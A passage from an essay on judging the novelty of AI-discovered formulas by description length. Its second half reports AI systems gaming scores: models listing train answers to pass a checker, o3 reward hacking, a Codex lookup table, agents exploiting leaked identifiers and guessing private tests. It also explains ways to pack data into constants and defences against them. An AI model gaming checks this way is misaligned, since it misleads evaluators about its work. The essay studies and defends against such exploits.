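- **Reasoning.** Many models work through a problem before they answer. The probability of the final formula is then spread over a vast number of possible chains of reasoning, some of which derive the formula instead of recalling it.
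- **Unknown training data.** Developers rarely publish everything a model has read. A short description may mean that the model read the formula, or that the formula was easy to guess.

A partial remedy for the last fault is to compare two models of similar ability, one trained before the formula was published and one after. If the formula has a much shorter description under the later model, its publication is a likely reason.

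PhysGym comes closest to varying B in an experiment, because it offers each problem with four levels of background. In theory, adding to B can lengthen the shortest description by no more than a constant, since a program can ignore input it does not need. Yet Chen and colleagues found that a model solved some problems with less information but failed them when given more. Their percentages match a single run per problem, so luck may explain part of this. Either way, a success rate is an unreliable estimate of L(H|B).

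### File compressors and compression progress

An ordinary file compressor can also give a conditional length. Let C(x) be the compressed size of a file x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x followed by y. The extra bits for y are

C(y|x) = C(xy) − C(x).

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi turn this into the normalized compression distance,

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

which is near 0 for almost identical files and near 1 for unrelated ones. With no knowledge of biology or music built in, it produced the accepted family tree of 24 species from their DNA, and it grouped 36 pieces of pop, jazz and classical music with six errors. Other researchers used a related measure to detect plagiarism in student programs, which is a similar problem to detecting a recalled formula.

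The distance has serious limits for formulas. The common compressor gzip finds repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, so x cannot be a whole literature. Gzip also compares characters, not meanings, so Newton's law solved for r looks like a different formula. Dividing by the total size also hides the amount of new content, which is the number an auditor wants. The same 6-bit change gives a distance of 0.22 in a 27-bit formula and 0.02 in a 270-bit formula.

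In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) applied the idea to the history of science, describing physicists as looking for a program that compresses their observations better than the best law so far. Newton's law of gravity compressed observations of falling objects, and Einstein's general relativity improved on that compression by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber counts an unusually large improvement in compression as a discovery.

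Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an artificial agent for such steps. The simplest reward is the number of bits the old compressor needs for the agent's whole history, minus the number the improved one needs for the same history. Both compressors must be measured on the same data, or the agent could seem to progress by collecting data that is easier to compress. The agent gets no reward for sitting in a dark room, where its observations are already fully predictable, or for watching random noise, which no compressor can learn to compress better.

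This reward is close to the gain, but it compares the full lengths of the old and new programs. Newton's law and its altered version take the same number of bits to write from scratch, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the program's length. The gain formula subtracts the 6 bits that describe the change, because Bob has the old law and still needs to learn what is different.

Few studies appear to have measured these quantities on formulas from AI systems. NewtonBench, PhysGym and SciLaws-Bench do not report L(H|B) or the gain in bits. *Curiosity as filling, compressing, and reconfiguring knowledge networks* (2022) measured compression progress in how people explore linked concepts. Individuals tended to build networks that were more compressible than randomly rewired ones, while collective knowledge networks showed this tendency only slightly.

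SciLaws-Bench supplies most of what is needed to calculate the gain. GPT-5.5's formula for chillers has 38% of the best published formula's error. If the errors follow a bell curve, it saves about 1.4 bits per measurement, or 1,400 bits over 1,000 measurements. A short formula takes fewer bits than that to state, so the gain would be positive whatever the exact value of L(H|B).

### Does the formula follow from known theory?

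Background knowledge contains principles as well as formulas, and a formula may follow from those principles even if nobody has written it down. *AI Descartes*, by Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), describes a system that checks this. A symbolic regression program first proposes formulas that fit the data. A theorem prover then tries to derive each one from axioms that people supplied. If it cannot, the system measures how far the formula's predictions are from those of the formula the axioms imply.

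For Kepler's third law, the axioms cover the center of mass, gravity, centrifugal force and the balance between these two forces. From data on pairs of orbiting stars, the program produced three candidate formulas for the period p, where d is the distance between the stars and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. In the units of these data, the true law is p = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)).

| Formula for p | Largest error on the data | Largest difference from theory at the same points |
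|---|---|---|
| 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) − m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²) | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| (√(d³) + m₁³m₂/√d)/√(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% |

The formulas' ranking by theory is the reverse of their ranking by fit. Here, counting bits might have been enough to choose the right formula without any theory, because the formula closest to the true law is also the shortest.

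Theory and bit count could disagree about a second problem, the amount of gas q that sticks to a surface at pressure p. In Irving Langmuir's theory, molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure and the number of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied ones. When the two rates balance, q = ap/(1 + bp) for some constants a and b. The prover confirmed that one candidate had this form:

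p/(0.00927p + 0.0759).

Its largest error was 13%. A rival with the same number of fitted constants had a largest error of only 5%:

(p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p).

The rival's form takes about 29 more bits to encode under the code of Bartlett and colleagues, but it saves about 1.5 bits per measurement, so an auditor who ignored the theory would prefer it with more than about 20 measurements. Yet it gives an impossible, negative amount of gas at pressures below 0.41 in the data's units.

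A mismatch can also mean that the theory is wrong. Cornelio and colleagues ran their system on measurements of how moving clocks slow down. It found −0.00563v² rather than Einstein's formula, though the two stay within 2% of each other up to a third of the speed of light. They then replaced the axiom that the speed of light is constant with a Newtonian one that implies no slowing. All the formulas found from the data were incompatible with the modified axioms, so the data supported Einstein's.

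AI-Descartes can only judge the formulas that the regression program happens to propose. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, use data and theory together from the start. Their system, AI-Hilbert, writes both the axioms and the unknown law as polynomials that equal zero. It looks for the polynomial q that minimizes

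(total error on the data) + λ × (distance from the nearest polynomial derivable from the axioms),

where λ sets how much the theory counts. If the axioms conflict, it can also select the subset that best explains the data.

When the distance is zero, AI-Hilbert returns a proof in the form of multipliers. A simpler version of Kepler's law shows how this works. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius r, with speed v and period p around a star of mass M, the axioms are

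- h₁ = v²r − GM = 0 (gravity supplies the force that keeps the planet on its circle)
- h₂ = vp − 2πr = 0 (the planet travels one circumference per period).

The law GMp² − 4π²r³ = 0 follows because

GMp² − 4π²r³ = −p² × h₁ + r(vp + 2πr) × h₂.

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side. Both h₁ and h₂ are zero, so the left-hand side is zero, and v has dropped out, so the astronomer need not have measured it.

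AI-Hilbert rediscovered Kepler's third law, Einstein's time dilation and the formula for the power of gravitational waves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* presents the two systems as examples of the reasoning that future AI scientists will need. For now, both need axioms in a form that a computer can use, which Cornelio and colleagues describe as scarce, and AI-Hilbert can handle only laws that can be written as polynomials.

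A formula can have a short description given known laws without being derivable from them. A law of gravity with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2 takes about 6 bits to describe given Newton's law, yet contradicts it. Planck's formula took about 10 bits to describe given Wien's, but no theorem prover could have derived it from the classical physics of 1900, so an auditor who accepted only derivable formulas would have rejected it.

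### Laws that are short to state but hard to find

One objection to using L(H|B) as a measure of novelty is that it might be small even for a law that is hard to derive from B. Given the two axioms for a circular orbit, Alice could describe Kepler's third law to Bob in a few bits by telling him to "eliminate v". A deep consequence of a theory might take equally few bits, although mathematicians could need decades to find it.

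The objection is correct about Kolmogorov complexity, which places no limit on computing time. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that processing x with a fixed program can increase its information about y by at most about the program's length. By this measure, a long derivation from B adds almost no information to B.

The ideal gain, computed with K in place of L, has the same defect. Sending H and then D is one way of describing D, so K(D|B) cannot exceed K(H|B) + K(D|H, B) by more than a constant. No law could then produce a substantial gain, because a Bob with unlimited time would have found it himself. L(D|B) therefore has to be the length of D under the best account that people have actually worked out, not the best one that B implies. A newly derived law can then have a tiny L(H|B) and a large gain, like the formula from another field in Alice's table.

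The difficulty can be counted by including computing time. One of Schmidhuber's measures adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so halving the time lowers the total by one bit. Suppose a law takes 20 bits to specify given B, but working it out takes 10¹² steps. The total is then about 20 + 40 = 60 bits. Alice could save Bob the computation by sending the proof, but that would make her message longer. The altered law of gravity still has a low total by this measure, since it takes a few bits to specify and hardly any time to work out.

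Running time captures some kinds of difficulty, but not the work of inventing a concept or deciding which measurement to make, and no code assigns bits to that work. L(H|B) is better understood as the distance between a law and existing knowledge than as a measure of the credit its discoverer deserves.

When a formula has a small L(H|B) and a large gain, an auditor should ask why nobody seems to be using it already. It may have been hard to derive, or nobody may have tried it on these data. Specialists may also already use it, and the auditor may have left it out of B. The auditor can check for this with a literature search before anyone calls the formula a discovery.

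## How a system can make a formula score as simpler than it is

A gain in bits is reliable only if the count includes everything the receiver needs to decode the message. Most practical scores leave something out, and a system that searches for a high score may raise its score by exploiting the omission before it finds a law. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

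### One constant that stores a whole data set

The number of adjustable constants is the easiest measure of complexity to defeat. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth formula that can reproduce any list of numbers between 0 and 1 with a single constant, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

Here x is a position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on) and τ is the number of bits kept for each value. By choosing suitable values of α, Boué used the formula to draw animals and produce the sound of a voice saying "Hello world".

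The trick is easier to follow without the sine. Suppose the list is 0.75, 0.25, 0.5, which in binary is 0.11, 0.01, 0.10. Writing the digits one after another gives α = 0.110110 in binary, or 0.84375 in decimal. Anyone can then read the list back:

1. The first two binary digits of α are 11, so the first value is 0.75.
2. Multiplying α by 4 moves its binary digits two places to the left and gives 11.0110. After the point, the next two digits are 01, so the second value is 0.25.
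3. Multiplying α by 16 gives 1101.10, so the third value is 0.10 in binary, or 0.5.

The full formula does the same with an angle measured in half turns. Doubling the angle moves its binary digits one place left, and the digits before the point have no effect because sin² repeats every half turn. The constant therefore stores the angles that produce the data.

Boué's worked example has 50 random values at 8 bits each, so the constant needs 400 binary digits, or about 120 decimal ones. A polynomial through the same 50 points makes a useful comparison:

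| Measure | Boué's formula | Polynomial with 50 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable constants | 1 | 50 |
| Penalty in AIC | 2 | 100 |
| Nodes | 11 | 197 |
| Bits needed for the constants | about 400 | at least 400 |

(The node counts treat squaring and the square root as single operators and write the polynomial in its most compact form.)

Only the last row shows that neither formula describes a pattern in the data. Listing the 50 random values without a formula takes 400 bits, so a code that counts the full length of the formula gives no saving. A measure that includes the constant's precision, like the one by Bartlett and colleagues, also gives about 400 bits, because the last value depends on the constant's last 8 digits. The formula also can't predict a 51st value, because the constant has no digits left to encode it. Boué takes the example as a reason to doubt parameter counts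 and to prefer measures such as minimum description length.

Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 53 bits per constant, enough for only six of the 50 values, so storing them all in one constant needs special software. But eight ordinary constants can together hold about 424 bits, enough for all 50. A limit on the number of constants therefore does not stop a system from storing a small data set in them.

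### What node counts and program lengths leave out

A node count has the same weakness, because a constant is one node however many digits it has. It also ignores what the operators contain. The special operator F cut the standard law of cosmic expansion from nine nodes to four, and an operator T(x) that looks up reading x in a stored table would cut any data set to two nodes. *LILO* (2023), a paper on programs that build their own libraries of reusable functions, describes the usual remedy of adding the library's description length to the total, so that T takes as many bits as the table inside it.

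Program length includes a lookup table only if the table is in the file that the auditor measures. A one-line call to an outside library can bring in a function of any size. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest the company ran in 2026, whose rules closed most of these gaps. Contestants had to build a language model to predict unseen web text as well as possible, which amounts to compressing it. The model's weights and training code together could take up at most 16 megabytes. According to a copy of the contest's rules, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, an entry could use training data during the test only if that data also fit within the limit.

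### Code lengths that no decoder could use

The contest scored entries in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the original text. Even this score can be wrong if nobody checks that the probabilities used to compute it add up to 1. Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.9 to each of four possible next letters. Whichever letter comes next then seems to need only 0.15 bits. But the four probabilities add up to 3.6, and by the Kraft inequality no decodable code can have lengths this short. Dividing each probability by 3.6 gives 1/4, so each letter actually needs 2 bits.

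An entry by the contestant Idan3011 (2026) contained an error of this kind. It combined a neural network with counts of short sequences of text, and its reported score was 0.39 bits per byte. The network alone apparently scored 1.15. When another contestant corrected the probabilities and reran the entry, it scored 1.51, worse than OpenAI's simple baseline of 1.22, so the whole improvement had come from the faulty sum.

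A different method, SLOT, adjusts 1,536 numbers for every 96 tokens of text. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio reports reaching 0.66 bits per byte with SLOT but is unsure how to interpret the result. If SLOT fits those numbers to the same tokens it then scores, Bob would need the numbers before he could decode the text. Even at one bit each, they would take 16 bits per token, several times as many as the compressed text. OpenAI accepted an entry that avoids this problem by scoring each piece of text before adapting to it, as Alice and Bob do in the prequential code.

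A system that fits a formula to measurements can shorten the residuals in similar ways if it makes certain choices after seeing the data:

- **The noise model.** If the system can set a separate uncertainty for each reading, it can make its formula pass exactly through one reading and claim a tiny uncertainty there. Each halving of that uncertainty takes another bit off the total, without limit.
- **The data.** If Alice leaves out the five of her 100 readings that fit worst, she still has to tell Bob which five they are, which takes 26 bits, and send them in full, which takes 50.
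- **The units.** A system can choose units in which a fitted constant equals 1 and then leave the constant out, although Bob needs to know the units to use the formula.

### Lists in place of rules

Language models have found similar gaps when asked for rules instead of equations. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models descriptions of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and asked them for a minimal logical rule for the eastbound trains, such as "it carries a red car". An automatic checker tested whether each answer gave the right direction for every train in the example. Some models just listed the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on. The list passed the check, although the instructions had asked for the pattern behind the directions.

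A list of the eastbound trains doesn't compress the data. If 10 of 20 trains are eastbound, naming those ten takes 17.5 bits, the same as recording the directions without a rule.

To catch the lists of names, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept their colors and other properties, and checked the same answers again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list fails because no train has the listed names anymore. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed before the renaming and failed after it.

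They gave each model 1,000 tasks and ran GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Tasks solved with a real rule (%) | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of the other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 68 | 32 | 10 |
| High | 80 | 84 | about 40 |

(The paper's text gives 84 shortcuts at high effort, but the figures in its table add up to 83.)

With more effort, the model found more real rules and more shortcuts, so the shortcuts seem to have replaced failed answers rather than correct ones. Most of the shortcuts came on the hardest tasks. A compatible explanation, from work cited in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), is that whether an agent uses an exploit depends on how complex the exploit is compared with the honest solution and on how well the agent can search.

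Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, a form of training that strengthens whatever behavior led to answers the checker accepted. The eight models they believe were trained without it produced no shortcuts. But two models that were trained with it, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, produced none either, and GPT-5-nano accounted for about three quarters of all the shortcuts. OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume their training method.

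A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with a checker that renamed the objects. They scored both copies with both checkers throughout. For the copy trained with the original checker, the two scores separated after about 250 steps and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end, while for the other copy the gap stayed close to zero. The original checker therefore caused the shortcuts in this model, though a test of one small model cannot show how often this happens in larger ones.

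GPT-5 produced only four shortcuts, but in at least one it wrote a list of named cars as a rule: a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or another named car, and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also encourage models to hide what they are doing. The evidence for this is weak. The task was to find a rule, so a model might use that form simply to follow the instructions, and the researchers could not see GPT-5's reasoning.

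### Stored data in formulas for real measurements

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* checks for stored data in every formula that a model submits for real measurements. An AI judge searches the code for lookup tables, long lists of numbers, averages copied from the data, and more constants than the problem allows.

| Model | Problems failed, out of 118 | Share (%) |
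|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4-mini | 5 each | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, GPT-5-mini | 4 each | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini | 2 each | 1.7 |
| GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1 each | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0 | 0.0 |

Across all 14 models, 53 of 1,652 attempts (3.2%) failed. The failure rate isn't closely related to ability. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, failed less often than Claude Opus 5.5, and a few problems account for most of the differences between models.

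A failure does not show that the model meant to cheat. The instructions told the model to optimize a named measure of fit and limited the number of constants, but they also asked for a physically reasonable formula. An analyst who cared only about prediction might well use a long table of fitted values, so some failures may be ordinary curve fitting in the wrong setting.

The check needs a judge because counting the official list of constants would miss most of them. In problems with a single group of data, models must leave that list empty and write the numbers directly into the code. Counting the numbers in the code would not be enough either. The proton problem allows eight constants, but its 37 training measurements, stored at 8 bits each, take 296 bits and would fit into six ordinary computer numbers. A formula could therefore store all the training data without exceeding the limit,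 though the test on stronger collisions would expose it.

### Exploits from training and exploits from instructions

A system may exploit a score because its training rewarded the same behavior, or because it worked out the exploit during the task from what it knows about the scoring. An auditor needs to tell these cases apart, because changing the instructions may stop an exploit that depends on them but do little about one learned in training.

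Ordinary test scores cannot distinguish the two. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed its score in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, and at a rate more than 43 times higher on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests that seeing the function made it easier to get around and drew the model's attention to the possibility. But the second collection was also harder and ran with different software, either of which could have raised the rate.

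Experiments that change only what the model knows are more informative, though the following ones did not involve formulas:

- **The rule for winning.** In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a model had to find a target site in a game and confirm it with a token. Without an explanation of this rule, it falsely declared the target found or the game unsolvable, or gave some other wrong verdict, in 18 of 59 games. After the researchers added one sentence of explanation, it did so in none of 58, and the number of games in which it tried to confirm a site rose from 4 to 42.
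- **The quantity scored.** *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how often models run over animals in a farming game. When Claude Sonnet 5 learned only that the game was an evaluation, its rate fell from 19% to 10%. When it learned that the treatment of animals counted toward its score, the rate fell below 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed significantly only in the second case.
- **The style of a test.** *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with and without the wording of a formal evaluation. That wording made the model better at following the required format, but its answers were hardly more accurate.

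Knowing the exact scoring criterion can therefore change a model's behavior a great deal, sometimes for the better. In the first game, the model had to do the required work to meet the criterion, but a system can achieve a low node count either by finding a simpler formula or by packing information into a constant.

An auditor could test for this by running the same search with three sets of instructions: one that doesn't mention complexity, one that says shorter formulas are better, and one that gives the exact rule for counting nodes. The auditor would then compare each formula's node count with the number of bits in a complete message. If formulas with low node counts and long messages appear only when the system is given the exact rule, it is probably using that rule to lower the count. If they appear with all three sets, the behavior more likely comes from training.

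### Defenses and what they miss

The best protection is to use the length of an actual message as the score. The auditor fixes a decoder before anyone sees the data, and the system submits a file from which that decoder must reproduce the data on a clean computer. Anything else the decoder needs, such as a new operator, a table or a choice of units, must be in the file. However long the system searches, its chance of saving k bits on random data is then at most 2^(−k). Boué's formula, the faulty probabilities and the operator T would all lose their advantage.

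The system may still find a regularity other than the one the auditor wanted. In one shortcut that Helff and colleagues print, the eastbound trains are numbered 0 to 9. A rule that selects numbers below 10 would be short and compress the directions, but it would depend only on how someone numbered the trains.

Renaming the trains would expose that rule. For formulas, the auditor can shuffle and renumber the rows, which would break Boué's formula because its x is only a position in the list. The auditor can also convert the units, along with the constants that carry them. This should leave a law's predictions unchanged, but a table keyed to the original numbers would fail. A model could still evade the renaming test by listing each eastbound train's full set of colors and cargoes, since that list would work under any names. The auditor would have to test the list on new trains to show that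 it does not generalize.

Held-out data are very effective at exposing stored answers. In *SpecBench* (2026), the coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It produced a lookup table that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program still selected it because it had access only to the visible test score. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning and found exploits in 60, mostly memorized sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct program.

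Held-out data offer no protection if the system can find the hidden answers. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. Blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%. A system cannot look up measurements made after it has submitted its formula. Held-out data are also less useful if the system can submit many formulas and see each score. Among 1,000 useless formulas, the best-scoring one could appear to save about 10 bits by chance.

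Auditors can also keep part of the scoring private. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, hides its grader and runs its own clean copy of the checking code. One agent stored answers to the public test cases, but this failed the hidden checks. Another tried without success to guess the numbers used to generate the private tests. Such attempts occurred in at most 5.3% of any model's runs, and tampering with the grader never raised a score.

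A small oversight can expose information that a test is meant to hide from an agent. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design drones that would survive in a simulated environment with hidden causes of failure. Some agents explored the simulator's software and found an identifier that revealed the hidden scenario. In those trials, drone survival rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The researchers then closed the leak.

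If an auditor keeps the goal itself secret, a model may fail because it wasn't given the criterion for success, as in the game with the confirmation token. The auditor can avoid this by publishing the criterion and hiding only the data and the individual checks.

Adding a penalty for each known exploit is less reliable. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested penalties from zero to 20 times their normal size in simulated systems of rules. As long as some reward remained available, the search kept moving toward loopholes that satisfied the new rules. A larger penalty on the number of nodes in a formula could likewise lead an equation-discovery system to encode more information in each constant.

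Exploits can also spread during a search. In OpenAI's contest, AI agents sometimes copied invalid entries with unusually good scores and developed them further. Submissions reached hundreds a day, too many for people to inspect, so OpenAI used an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review. Genetic programs build new formulas from their highest-scoring ones, so they could spread an exploit in the same way. Checking candidates for stored data during the search would stop an exploit before it displaces valid formulas.
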